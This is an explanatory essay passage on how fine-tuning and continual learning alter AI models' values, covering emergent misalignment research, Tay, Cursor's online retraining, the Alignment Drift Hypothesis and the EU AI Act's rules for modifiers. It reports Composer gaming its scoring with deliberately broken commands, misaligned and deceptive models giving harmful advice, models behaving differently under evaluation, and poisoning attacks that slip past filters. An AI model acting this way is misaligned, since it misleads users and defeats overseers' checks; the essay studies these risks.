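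The evidence on model size is mixed. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) tested eight open models with 13 datasets and found no clear relationship between size and susceptibility. Wang and colleagues cite work in which a model with 14 billion weights, small by current standards, gave misaligned answers 40% of the time. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a study in which open models had rates well under 1%. These studies used different data, questions and scoring, any of which can change the result substantially.

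*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment could behave very differently, and that a model with a low overall rate could still show a large shift in one kind of behaviour. Deception increased more consistently than other kinds of misaligned behaviour.

Outsiders can test the newest closed models only in limited ways. As of June 2026, GPT-4.1 was the largest frontier model that OpenAI let the public fine-tune, according to *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026). Open models are easier to test, and Li and colleagues produced emergent misalignment in Qwen3.5-27B, a 2026 release, so another year of progress in training had not made open models immune.

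### Weaker refusals are a different change

Emergent misalignment is easy to confuse with an older finding, that fine-tuning on harmless data could weaken a model's refusals. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues reported this in 2023 in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, the study that included the 20-cent attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

Later work has mostly confirmed this. Training on as few as 100 harmless examples can severely weaken a model's safeguards, according to *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026). *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* cites research in which examples containing lists, bullet points or mathematical formatting did the most damage. No filter for harmful content would catch such examples.

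The models can become less safe while keeping most of their reasoning ability. In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026), harmless training made Kimi-Audio, a model that takes spoken input, comply with harmful requests 53 percentage points more often on one test. Its score on a reasoning test fell by only about five points.

Weak refusals lead to harm only when someone asks for something harmful, but emergent misalignment can hurt a user who asks a harmless question, such as what to do when bored. The two changes can also occur separately. Evans reported that the insecure-code model still refused most harmful requests. Wang and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse and found no general misalignment, although the model had a few specific faults, such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user.

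So a company that checks only whether its copy refuses harmful requests could easily miss emergent misalignment. Rao and colleagues ran a standard refusal test on their misaligned models and saw no strong signal. Refusal and misalignment aren't completely separate, though. When Wang and colleagues trained the version without refusals on ordinary human-written data, its existing faults became up to three times as common.

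### What ordinary customers are likely to cause

These experiments show how a given dataset affects a model, but not how many customers have a similar dataset. Few companies would knowingly train a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code.

Training a model on natural human mistakes seems to do less harm than training it on bad advice that researchers generate with AI. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on vulnerable code from real projects and on wrong answers to mathematics questions, all written by humans. Once they excluded models that had become incoherent, under 1% of answers were misaligned, and the toxic persona feature was barely active. They didn't rule out a stronger effect from nastier human data.

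The amount of bad data also matters. In experiments that mixed good and bad examples, mild misalignment appeared when a quarter of the health advice was subtly wrong, but for code the bad share had to reach three-quarters. Those figures come from standard questions, which can miss faults that only certain prompts trigger, so they shouldn't be treated as safe limits.

Some customers want behaviour that most people would find objectionable, without wanting a malicious model. *Emergent Misalignment and the Anthropic Dispute* describes a small test of whether training a model for such behaviour also misaligns it more broadly. The test was prompted by the US military's wish to use Claude without Anthropic's restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The researchers trained a small open model on 3,000 examples of advice that badly eroded people's privacy, and 11.25%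 of its answers to other questions were misaligned. A milder version of the data left the rate at 0.25%, the same as before training. Examples of rash autonomous action had no such effect either. The risk of broader misalignment may therefore depend on how extreme the behaviour in the training data is, though a test on one small model is weak evidence about Claude.

There is some evidence of weaker refusals in models that people made in good faith. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared medical models with the general models they were built from. UltraMedical was consistently safer, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe. *Safety Direction Adapter* also measured real copies from a public library, but its researchers chose them for variety and good documentation, and they say the sample isn't random.

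Weakened refusals are probably fairly common among fine-tuned models, and emergent misalignment is probably uncommon unless much of the data is bad. This judgement is based on selected cases, and estimating percentages would likely require the records of a company that sells fine-tuning. Carlos Carrasco-Farré, one of the experts whom Science Media Centre Spain consulted, thought the risk was low for the general public and higher for organisations that fine-tune models or buy fine-tuned ones.

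### An auditor that distrusts harmless data

A company that sells fine-tuning has to decide which customers' jobs to block. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, built an AI agent to help. The agent can read the customer's data, question the model before and after training, and run safety tests. It then scores the job's risk from 0 to 10.

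Egler and colleagues tested the auditing agent on eight attacks and five harmless jobs, auditing each one 20 times. They set the threshold so that the agent wrongly flagged harmless jobs in 1% of audits. At that threshold, it caught attacks in 56.2% of audits. This is a respectable result, because a simple filter on the data would have caught none of these attacks, but an attacker would still often get through.

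The agent often gave harmless jobs high suspicion scores, and it could have caught more attacks if it had scored those jobs lower. Extra tools raised the scores of attacks, but also of some harmless jobs. Egler and colleagues concede that the agent's suspicion was sometimes justified. For instance, a model they had trained on Kashmiri, a language with little available data, occasionally failed to refuse harmful requests.

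They had labelled each job in advance as an attack or as harmless. Betley and colleagues' insecure code counted as an attack, and the teaching version as harmless. But Betley and colleagues weren't attacking anyone, and Dubiński and colleagues later showed that the teaching version can misalign GPT-4.1 in some contexts. If the agent gave the teaching version a high score, the labels counted that as an error, even though the agent may have been right that the model was misaligned.

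### One set of weights, two labels

Suppose a software company fine-tunes a model on its old code, unaware that most of it is insecure, and ends up with a copy like the one Betley and colleagues produced. Like the accounting firm, the company hasn't misused the model under Google DeepMind's definitions, but the copy is misaligned by both the company's standard and the original developer's.

The toxic persona feature is a plausible example of what Shah and colleagues call an intrinsic reason for harm. In Wang and colleagues' main comparison, the feature's activity separated every misaligned copy from every aligned one.

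Suppose a saboteur trains the same model on the same examples, hoping to hurt whoever uses it. Wang and colleagues list both carelessness with data and deliberate poisoning as ways this kind of misalignment could arise in practice. Training involves some randomness, so two runs seldom match exactly, but with the same settings and random choices, the saboteur's weights would be identical to the company's, because motive plays no part in the calculation. Yet only the saboteur has misused the model. A researcher who repeated the run to study it would also get those weights, without having misused the model or been careless.

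In the teaching experiment, by contrast, a difference in purpose did change the weights, because the users stated their purpose in the training examples. The saboteur's purpose isn't written in the data, so it can't affect what the model learns.

The misuse label therefore describes what a person did and why, not the copy that resulted. The distinction still matters, because a company that discovers the fault will probably withdraw its copy, whereas a saboteur will try to get people to use theirs and may come back with better-disguised data. A provider would be right to close the saboteur's account and warn the company. But someone who asks for help with a hangover runs the same risk of bad advice from either copy, and the same further training might repair both.

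So the saboteur's copy should get both labels, misuse for how it was made and misalignment for how it behaves. An assessor who labels it only as misuse may never check how it behaves when nobody is trying to abuse it.

People who download a copy of a model may be unable to find out who made it or why. *Safety Direction Adapter* describes organisations that must decide whether to use, block or patch a model when they know only part of the supplier's training recipe. They can't learn the supplier's intentions by testing how the copy behaves. Knowing the training data would help them more than knowing the supplier's motives, because they could write test questions that resemble the data. Dubiński and colleagues found hidden faults with questions of that kind.

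## Models that learn from their users: Tay and continual learning

To make each retrained copy described so far, someone gathered examples and ran a training job. But when a system learns while people use it, strangers can change it just by talking to it. In March 2016, Microsoft released a chatbot of this kind called Tay, which imitated an American teenager on Twitter and a few messaging services.

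### Sixteen hours on Twitter

Microsoft launched Tay on 23 March. According to IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft’s Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019), engineers had trained it on anonymised public data and material by professional comedians, and planned for it to learn more language from its conversations. Microsoft presented this learning as the attraction. The Los Angeles Times' *Microsoft kills ‘inappropriate’ AI chatbot that learned too much online* (2016) reported the company's promise: "The more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets."

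A few hours after the launch, someone on the message board 4chan posted a link to Tay's account and encouraged others to flood it with racist, misogynistic and antisemitic language. Tay was soon praising Hitler and tweeting that feminists should burn in hell. Microsoft suspended the account after about 16 hours and more than 95,000 tweets.

Microsoft blamed a "coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills". Microsoft's Peter Lee apologised in *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016) and took "full responsibility for not seeing this possibility ahead of time", but he also called the episode a coordinated attack on a vulnerability.

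A week later Microsoft accidentally put Tay back online during testing, Fortune (2016) reported. Tay tweeted "You are too fast, please take a rest" several times a second to more than 200,000 followers before it went offline again.

### Repetition and learning

Much of Tay's worst output came from a feature that involved no learning. Users could make Tay tweet any text by telling it to "repeat after me". The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016) reviewed Tay's tweets and found that many of the nastiest were produced this way.

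Tay also posted some offensive tweets without such a request. In the best-known case, a user having an unremarkable chat with Tay asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist. Tay replied that Gervais had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism".

People disagree about what this reply shows. IEEE Spectrum takes it as evidence that Tay had absorbed some of the trolls' language. PromptRiskDB reproduces a case study from MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. According to the case study, the attackers used the repeat function to skew the data Tay learned from, and Tay then used the same language with innocent users. But Kris Hammond, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, told the Los Angeles Times that Tay had not learned racism. He thought it was a "call and response" program that reflected what people had told it.

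The public evidence that Tay learned from its users is fairly weak. Its original training on public data could have produced the Gervais reply without any input from trolls. Within 15 hours, Tay called feminism a "cult" and a "cancer" but also said "i love feminism now", so even if it was learning from some of the abuse, as The Verge thought, it hadn't acquired a coherent ideology. If values are stable tendencies, Tay's values may have drifted very little. The case is still useful because Microsoft intended strangers to be able to change Tay.

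### The decision to learn from strangers

As Microsoft described it, Tay was a case of misuse, and the trolls did mean to make it behave badly. But Microsoft chose to let Tay learn from anyone on Twitter, where abuse was common.

Microsoft had taken some precautions. Lee wrote that the company had built in a lot of filtering and had stress-tested Tay. New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* mentions prepared responses on sensitive subjects such as Eric Garner, who died in 2014 after police put him in a chokehold. So Hammond was probably too harsh in suggesting that Microsoft had made no effort to prepare Tay for difficult topics. Caroline Sinders, who worked on chatbots at another company, still called Tay "an example of bad design" and said that a system that learns from its input needs constant maintenance.

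Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017) argue in *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming* that other learning software shares Tay's vulnerability. They define learning software as software that changes its program in response to its interactions. Its developers can't be confident about what it will do later, so they should expect surprises. With ordinary software, developers settle the code before release, and somebody can usually trace an error to the code that caused it. Miller and colleagues adapt the legal maxim about ignorance of the law, writing that ignorance of a program's future behaviour is no excuse.

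They thought Microsoft should have restricted Tay's early conversations to volunteers in a controlled setting. They also thought staff should have monitored Tay closely enough, at least on the first day, to keep offensive tweets from the public. Trolls would then have had no audience and no way of knowing whether they were succeeding. This wouldn't be practical for a product with millions of users, but Tay was an experiment.

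Miller and colleagues hold that developers and trainers share the responsibility, so they don't excuse the attackers. The Future of Life Institute's *Tay the Racist Chatbot* (2016) explains why dividing that responsibility may be difficult. When bad behaviour results from thousands of small lessons, it may be unfair to hold any one teacher legally responsible, and some teachers may not know that a machine is learning from them. The article expected the law to give developers some duty to guard their systems against corruption.

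Tay also makes it harder to say who controlled the change. When an accounting firm fine-tunes a model, the firm chooses the data and runs the training. Tay's attackers supplied data, but Microsoft had decided to let Tay learn from strangers' messages, and only Microsoft could switch the learning off. Calling the episode misuse suggests blocking trolls as the fix, but the bot would still have learned from everyone else. Microsoft's next chatbot, Zo, avoided politics and religion altogether.

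### Where a system keeps what it learns

Researchers now call this kind of learning continual learning. *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, the introduction to a 2026 series of posts on the forum LessWrong, counts a system as a continual learner if it undergoes lasting updates during deployment. These updates can change the model's weights, a store of memories, the tools the system uses or the program that calls the model.

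| What changes | Example | Are the weights frozen? | How someone could undo it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stored text | A coding agent's file of notes about a project | Yes | Read the notes and delete the bad ones |
| Stored internal activity | A compressed memory that the model reads directly | Yes | Delete the memory, though people may not be able to read it |
| Weights | A coding model that its developer retrains on users' reactions | No | Go back to an earlier version |

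Coding agents such as Claude Code already store instructions and lessons as text, in files called CLAUDE.md and SKILL.md. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative doesn't count this as continual learning. It reserves the term for changes to a model's weights, partly because these are much harder to correct. Someone can delete a harmful document, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights.

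This is a good reason to distinguish the two kinds of learning, but memory can still change what a system does. Suppose a coding agent writes itself a note that the security team always approves requests for passwords. The next day it may hand over a password without asking, although its weights are the same ones the developer tested. In the notation of Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, the note is part of the internal state *z*, so testing the agent without the note means testing a different system. The first step of the frozen-weights argument fails here, though the second still holds.

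*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, the third post in the LessWrong series, adds a distinction between bounded updates and unbounded ones, which can let a system drift arbitrarily far from the version its developer tested. According to the post, the risks are much worse when updates are unbounded and people can't read them, and worse still when many running copies share them. An agent that only writes notes is usually at the safer end of this range, but notes are easy to copy, so a system that kept its whole learned character in text files could spread without anyone stealing its weights.

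According to the post, AI companies are somewhat unlikely to offer agents with unbounded, unreadable updates to the public. It predicts that open-source versions will appear once the technology is widespread, and that companies could be pushed to follow if those versions were much more capable.

### A coding model retrained every few hours

In January 2026 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative wrote that continual learning at scale had not reached frontier models. Cursor, which makes programming software, comes close to being an exception because it retrains two of its models on what its users do.

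The simpler one, Tab, suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing a key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, gives an example in which the model receives 0.75 points in training for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for staying silent. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected score of a suggestion is 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*), or *p* − 0.25, so the model does best by making a suggestion only when *p* is above 0.25. The real scoring is more complicated, but training with it led Tab to make 21% fewer suggestions, with a 28% higher acceptance rate.

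This changes Tab's tendency to interrupt. The people who supply the data are just writing code. When Cursor's engineers described the method, Tab was handling over 400 million requests a day, so no single user had much influence.

Cursor also applies the approach to Composer, a model that carries out longer programming tasks. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle of about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens (the pieces of text that models process) from users' sessions, turns users' reactions into scores and uses them to adjust the model's weights. It then tests that the new version isn't significantly worse before releasing it. In a comparison involving Composer 1.5, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

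Training of this kind can go wrong without any attacker. Composer learned to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky, because it lost no points for code it hadn't written. Without a correction, it would have made fewer and fewer edits. Composer also learned to issue a deliberately broken command when it was likely to fail a task, because Cursor was discarding examples with broken commands instead of penalising them. Cursor noticed both problems and corrected the scoring.

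The company's staff argue that such tricks are harder to get away with among real users than in a simulation, because users complain when the work isn't done. This seems right for tricks that annoy people, but it is less reassuring about changes that users like, such as a model agreeing to more than it should. Jackson and colleagues list a coding benchmark among their tests, but their account doesn't mention any tests of refusals or honesty.

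Composer's weights stay frozen between releases, so Cursor still follows the usual cycle of training, testing and release, but has shortened it. A test report on Composer could still be out of date the same day.

Cursor is a third party in some of this work. It built Composer 2 and 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. If Cursor retrains these versions in the same way, its users are helping to change a model derived from Moonshot's, while Moonshot's published weights stay the same.

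### Three routes to different values

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes three ways in which a system's values might change as it learns on the job.

Before release, a developer can choose training tasks carefully and remove those known to cause emergent misalignment. But a continual learner might get most of its training from whatever work customers give it, which nobody chose with values in mind. The post compares this with jobs that reward billable hours, which can make people less honest about how they spend their time. Composer's clarifying questions are a mild, real example.

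**Reflection on goals.** A system with several values may notice that they conflict, for instance when an honest answer would be harmful, and decide which comes first. It may also replace many specific values with one broad principle, as a person with ordinary moral views might become a utilitarian and judge everything by its effect on welfare. A continual learner could keep such conclusions, which a chatbot without memory loses when the conversation ends. According to the post, other researchers disagree about how likely this is, and some of the resulting changes might be improvements.

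**Spread between copies.** If many running copies share a memory or receive the same weight updates, a value that one copy picks up can reach the others. Values that favour gaining influence may spread best, because a copy that holds them has a reason to pass them on.

These three routes could also combine. A model might pick up a bad habit from its work, turn it into a general goal through reflection, and pass the goal on through a shared memory. Composer's tricks are evidence for the first route. The second is mostly an argument about how more capable systems will behave. Agents that share a file of notes already have the means for the third.

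### Attack, ordinary use and learning

Fine-tuning services can filter a customer's whole dataset at once, but a continual learner may receive the same data over several weeks. According to the LessWrong post, an attacker could present harmful examples one at a time, which makes them much harder to detect. A filter might pass every message and miss the pattern across them. Developers could filter what the system stores as well as what it receives, which is practical if it stores what it learns as text. They could also block learning from conversations that look suspicious.

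Both remedies depend on someone recognising a bad lesson, but the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes a case where the individual lessons are fine. Its hypothetical coding assistant, CodeBot, updates its weights when users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. Before release, CodeBot refuses to write malware and gives only limited help with known security flaws. Then users start objecting to its refusals. Some say they are security professionals who need the code to test a client's defences, and many are telling the truth. Others are annoyed developers trying to get their work done.

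If CodeBot learns from what satisfies its users, it learns that users who object to a refusal usually have legitimate requests. Over thousands of conversations it refuses less and less, even though nobody has attacked it and each user who objected may have been right.

An attacker who wanted the same result could send the same messages. The developer's records would show a user who objected to a refusal and was pleased when CodeBot complied, whether that user was a criminal or a penetration tester. The 4chan posts revealed the intentions of Tay's attackers, but a patient attacker wouldn't announce a campaign in public. Misuse, ordinary use and successful learning could therefore all produce the same records and change CodeBot's weights in the same way.

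As with the insecure-code copies, the misuse label fits only the attacker, while the resulting model may be misaligned either way. The designer is easier to identify than with a downloaded copy, because the developer runs CodeBot's updates and decides what they reward. The cause of a particular failure would still be hard to find. According to the Oxford article, it might lie in the original training, in what CodeBot learned later, or in both together.

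Testing CodeBot more often would help, but CodeBot could also learn from the tests. It might come to recognise formal, systematic questions as a sign of an evaluation and be more careful when it sees them. Testers also can't easily recreate months of a system's memories before release. In a 2026 conference talk, *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, Chan addresses the related problem that learning new things can overwrite old ones. If a model can work out from its context which task it is doing, updates to its weights might be better targeted. That might also protect safety training, though the talk's abstract is about forgetting in general.

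### The Alignment Drift Hypothesis

In *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?*, Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal examine whether small changes like these would add up. Under their Alignment Drift Hypothesis, an AI system that starts out aligned will generally become misaligned if people modify it enough times, even if the modifications select for alignment, as long as the selection relies on fixed and unreliable measures.

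The first part depends on their analogy of the warm pot in a cold room, which treats alignment as a special arrangement. The second part adds a burner, which keeps the pot warm until the gas runs out. Similarly, a developer can keep correcting a model until the developer's measures of alignment stop working. Something like this already happens when a model trains for too long against a fixed scoring system and learns to exploit the system's flaws, for example by using words that happen to score well.

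Clymer and colleagues then raise an objection to their own argument. If a developer corrects every misaligned model it detects, only hidden misalignment can build up. But a model that is misaligned and hides it well also requires a very particular setting of the weights, so it isn't obvious why random changes would lead there. The hypothesis holds only if many more settings of the weights produce hidden misalignment than alignment, and if training can move a model from alignment to hidden misalignment without making it noticeably worse at its work. They knew of no experiments that had tested these claims.

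### A population of 10,000 agents

To estimate how fast drift might occur, Clymer and colleagues simulated 10,000 agents. Each agent starts aligned and has some chance of becoming misaligned at each step. It also has a fixed trait that makes its misalignment either detectable or undetectable. The simulation removes detectable agents that become misaligned and replaces them with new aligned agents, whose traits are drawn from those in the current population.

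Drift in this model slows over time because the agents that drift quickly are mostly caught early, leaving the stable ones. After *t* steps, a typical remaining agent takes a time roughly proportional to *t* to drift, so the share of agents that drift at each step is roughly proportional to 1/*t*. The sum of these shares grows roughly as the logarithm of *t*, so alignment falls by about as much between steps 10 and 20 as between steps 20 and 40.

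Even logarithmic drift can do a lot of damage early on. When few of the original agents were very stable, undetectable misalignment had more time to accumulate before the drift levelled off. The simulation can't show which starting population is realistic.

Evidence from real models is mixed. Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken safety training, which fits the hypothesis. But DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek hadn't trained to be harmless or honest, seemed mostly benign in its written reasoning. Clymer and colleagues also fine-tuned two models on ordinary instructions and tested whether they would break the law to protect themselves. A Llama model with 70 billion weights hardly changed. GPT-4o-mini became more misaligned and then less so, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

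They conclude that the hypothesis is "probably false, at least with respect to current LLM agents", and expect it to prove either wrong or unimportant in practice. Most of the misalignment they had seen looked like a character from the training text or a behaviour that training had rewarded, rather than a goal the model had arrived at by chance. That is reassuring about random drift, but less so about CodeBot, because its learning process rewards giving in.

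### Copies that nobody corrects

Both the objection and the simulation assume that the developer looks for misalignment and removes what it finds. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't do this for their copies, and they may not try to do it themselves.

The objection is much weaker without such checks. In a copy that nobody tests, misalignment can persist without being well hidden, and random changes are far more likely to produce misalignment of any kind than the well-hidden kind. Some of it would be obvious enough that users would complain, but an accounting firm's staff could work with a model for years without asking it anything it ought to refuse.

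The simulation would also change if nobody removed misaligned agents, because the fast drifters would stay in the population and no aligned agents would replace them. With a 1% chance of drifting at each step, only about 37% of agents would still be aligned after 100 steps. The 1% figure is arbitrary, but without correction the aligned share can only fall.

This matters less for the retrained copies that exist today, because the hypothesis is about many successive modifications and a firm that fine-tunes a model once has made only one. It applies better to copies of copies, such as the models people have fine-tuned from R1 1776, and better still to an open model that keeps learning after a firm installs it. Cursor caught Composer's habit of asking questions because it was tracking how often the model edited code. A firm whose model learned from its staff's corrections would need to track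 refusals and honesty in a similar way, and have someone watch for changes.

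## The EU AI Act: when a modifier becomes the provider

The law partly determines whether anyone has to monitor a retrained copy for such changes. The European Union's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, roughly whoever develops the model and puts it on the market under their own name. But as the law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out, the Act doesn't specify who is responsible once another company has fine-tuned the model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) are meant to clarify this. They aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission enforces these duties and says it will follow its own interpretation.

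Under the Commission's rule, whether someone who modifies a model becomes its provider depends on how much they changed it, whatever their reason. A criminal and an accounting firm that did the same training would be classified the same way, so applying the rule doesn't require deciding whose intentions count.

### The one-third rule

The Commission generally counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. A model that can only transcribe speech does not count, however much training it has had. Above 10^25 operations, the Act presumes that a model is among the most advanced and poses "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risks such as those to public health, safety or fundamental rights. The model's provider then has extra duties.

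Someone who modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the modified version only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. This is in line with EU product rules, under which a major overhaul can make an existing product a new one. The Commission's indicative criterion is whether the modification took more than a third of the compute (the total number of operations) used to train the original.

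The modifier may not know that figure, for instance because the developer never shared it. If the modifier can't estimate it either, the Commission substitutes a third of 10^25 operations if the original model has systemic risk and a third of 10^23 if it doesn't.

A company may become a provider even if it keeps its retrained copy in-house. The Commission counts a model as on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential to serving its customers. An accounting firm could therefore be a provider if it retrained a model on a large enough scale and had only its own staff use it for clients' books.

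The Commission treats everything the original provider does to its own model, from the start of the main training run onwards, as part of the same model's lifecycle. An outsider who overhauled a released model using half the original compute would therefore have a new model, while the original provider would not. If Cursor counts as the provider of Composer, Composer legally remains the same model even though Cursor updates it every five hours.

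When a customer fine-tunes a model through a company's service, it may be unclear which of them modified it. The Commission would decide case by case, and says that control of the weights may be an important factor. Anthropic keeps the weights when a customer fine-tunes Claude Haiku 4.5. If the Commission concluded that Anthropic was the modifier, the fine-tuned copy would count as a later stage of Anthropic's own model, however little compute the fine-tuning used. Providers of models with systemic risk must assess that risk throughout the model's life, so it would be harder for them to justify not evaluating the alignment of customers' copies.

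### A worked example

The Commission estimates that training a dense large language model takes about 6 × *P* × *D* operations, where *P* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. In a dense model, every weight takes part in processing every token.

Suppose the accounting firm fine-tunes a dense model with 20 billion weights on 10 million tokens of invoices and letters. This takes about 6 × 20 billion × 10 million operations, or 1.2 × 10^18. The threshold that applies depends on what the firm knows about the original model.

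| What the firm knows | Threshold in operations | Threshold compared with the firm's training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The original trained on 10 trillion tokens | 4 × 10^23 | About 330,000 times as much |
| Compute unknown, no systemic risk | 3.3 × 10^22 | Nearly 28,000 times as much |
| Compute unknown, systemic risk | 3.3 × 10^24 | About 2.8 million times as much |

When the firm knows the original model's compute, the test is whether the firm used more than a third as many tokens as the original developer, because the 6 and the number of weights appear on both sides and cancel. In the first row, the firm would need more than 3.3 trillion tokens, which is over three billion invoices and letters at 1,000 tokens each.

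Fine-tuning can change a model's values with far less data than this. At 1,000 tokens each, the 6,000 examples of insecure code that misaligned GPT-4o would total 6 million tokens. The 40,000 prompts Perplexity used to remove R1's censorship would total 400 million tokens even at 10,000 tokens each, a tiny fraction of the trillions that large models train on. A company that did the same today would almost certainly not become the provider of the modified model.

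### What a new provider has to do

For now, the European Commission expects modifiers to become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", according to its *General FAQ*. The duties of those who become providers cover the modification, not the whole model. They must document their changes for the authorities and for companies that build products on the modified copy, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the new training data. Modifiers based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there.

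The technical documentation describes how the provider trained and tested the model and what its evaluations found. This could reveal a change in values if the modifier happened to test for one. But a modifier that publishes its copy free of charge, with open weights and a suitable licence, doesn't have to produce the documentation unless the model has systemic risk. It still has to summarise its training data. The summary could help someone using the copy to test it, because questions that resemble the training data are good at exposing hidden faults.

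The duties are much heavier when the original model has systemic risk. If the modifier becomes the provider, the Commission presumes that the new model is also among the most advanced. The modifier must then notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model (including with adversarial prompts), reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. These duties would require the modifier to examine the copy's behaviour closely, but they apply only to someone who used at least several million times more computing than the accounting firm did, assuming the original model took over 10^25 operations to train.

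### Why the Commission chose compute

Companies can usually calculate compute themselves before they start training. The Commission wanted a test that small firms could apply easily, and it accepts any estimate that the provider believes is accurate to within 30%. A spokesperson told The Stack that businesses that make only a small modification "should not be unduly burdened" with the full set of obligations.

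The Commission also expects a modification of this size to change the model significantly. It would probably involve a lot of new data, so a copyright policy and a data summary would be useful. If the original model has systemic risk, the Commission thinks the original provider couldn't reasonably foresee how such a large modification would change that risk.

The threshold is relative because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model. Under a fixed threshold, fine-tuning a large model could exceed the limit even if fine-tuning a small model on the same data would stay well below it.

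This justifies adjusting for the number of weights, but the rule also adjusts for how much data the original developer used. Suppose two models each have 20 billion weights, but one was trained on 5 trillion tokens and the other on 10 trillion. Fine-tuning either on the same invoices takes the same compute, but the threshold for the second model is twice as high. It isn't obvious why the original developer's use of more data should let the firm do twice as much retraining before it becomes the provider.

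A more basic objection is that compute doesn't measure a change in behaviour. The Commission calls it "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" and doesn't suggest that it tracks honesty or refusals. Values are also not among the three things that have to change. The Act ties systemic risk to the abilities of the most advanced models, so a weaker model could become much more willing to help a poisoner without any change that counts under the rule.

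For the most advanced models, the rule's wording and its numerical test can conflict. Removing such a model's refusals might greatly increase its systemic risk with very little training. Whoever did this would seem to be the new provider under the wording but not under the numerical test. The guidelines call the test indicative and require a case-by-case assessment, whereas the FAQ says that modifiers become providers "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original compute. The guidelines are the fuller statement, so it seems better to treat the test as indicative, but a company that relied on the FAQ would have a reasonable complaint.

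If the rule were based on behaviour, regulators would have to choose a safety benchmark and defend the choice, because different benchmarks can give different results for the same copy. Firms would also learn whether they were providers only after training and testing their copies. Compute is a sensible basis for deciding who has to do the paperwork, but a poor guide to which copies need a safety test. Regulators could require modifiers to run a short test of refusals and honesty without making them providers.

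The Commission says it will keep looking for other measures of generality and capabilities, and may use benchmarks in future to decide whether a model is general-purpose. Such measures wouldn't reveal a change in a model's values.

### What the original provider has to foresee

If only very large modifications are unforeseeable, the original provider should presumably consider smaller ones when it assesses systemic risk. The Commission doesn't put it this way, but otherwise nobody would be responsible for assessing the systemic risk from smaller modifications.

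This is feasible for deliberate attacks, as OpenAI's study of gpt-oss showed. Accidental changes are harder to anticipate, but a developer could still fine-tune its model on a few ordinary datasets, measure how refusals and honesty change, and tell customers what it found.

Providers can show that they meet their duties by following the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, a voluntary document that independent experts drafted. Its Safety and Security chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), is for providers of models with systemic risk. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, they must always assess four risks:

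- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
- loss of control
- offensive use in cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

They also have to look for other systemic risks. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists the broad types to consider, including risks to public safety, fundamental rights and society. For each risk, providers estimate how likely and severe the harm is. If the risk is unacceptable, they add safeguards and assess it again.

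Misalignment would mostly fall under loss of control. The weapons and cyber risks mostly concern people who mean harm, and manipulation could come from either a person or a misaligned model. A provider that follows the Code therefore has to consider both deliberate harm and a model that escapes control, and can study a retrained copy without first deciding whether it is a case of misuse, misalignment or neither.

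But the Code addresses the most serious risks from the most advanced models. If an insurer's copy of a weaker model learned to mislead policyholders, it could do a good deal of harm without coming close to any of the four risks.

### Amendments and enforcement in 2026

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026. The amendments delayed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as safety components in regulated products, until December 2027 or August 2028. The law firm Steptoe reports that the amendments took effect on 27 July and did not suspend or postpone the duties for general-purpose models.

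High-risk systems have a separate rule on modifiers. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), when someone else becomes the provider of a changed system, the original provider stops being the provider of that particular system. It must still cooperate with the new provider, including by sharing known limitations and ways the system can fail. The original provider can avoid this duty by stating clearly that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one.

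This duty to pass on information would be useful for retrained models too. The one-third rule makes the modifier responsible only after a very large amount of training, whereas the high-risk rule makes the modifier the new provider and requires the old provider to help.

The amendments also ban AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026. A provider breaks it by supplying a system meant to generate such material, or one that lacks reasonable safeguards when such output is foreseeable and reproducible "without requiring significant technical modification". A deployer, someone who uses the system, breaks the ban only by using it to generate such material. Responsibility under the ban does not depend on the number of computing operations.

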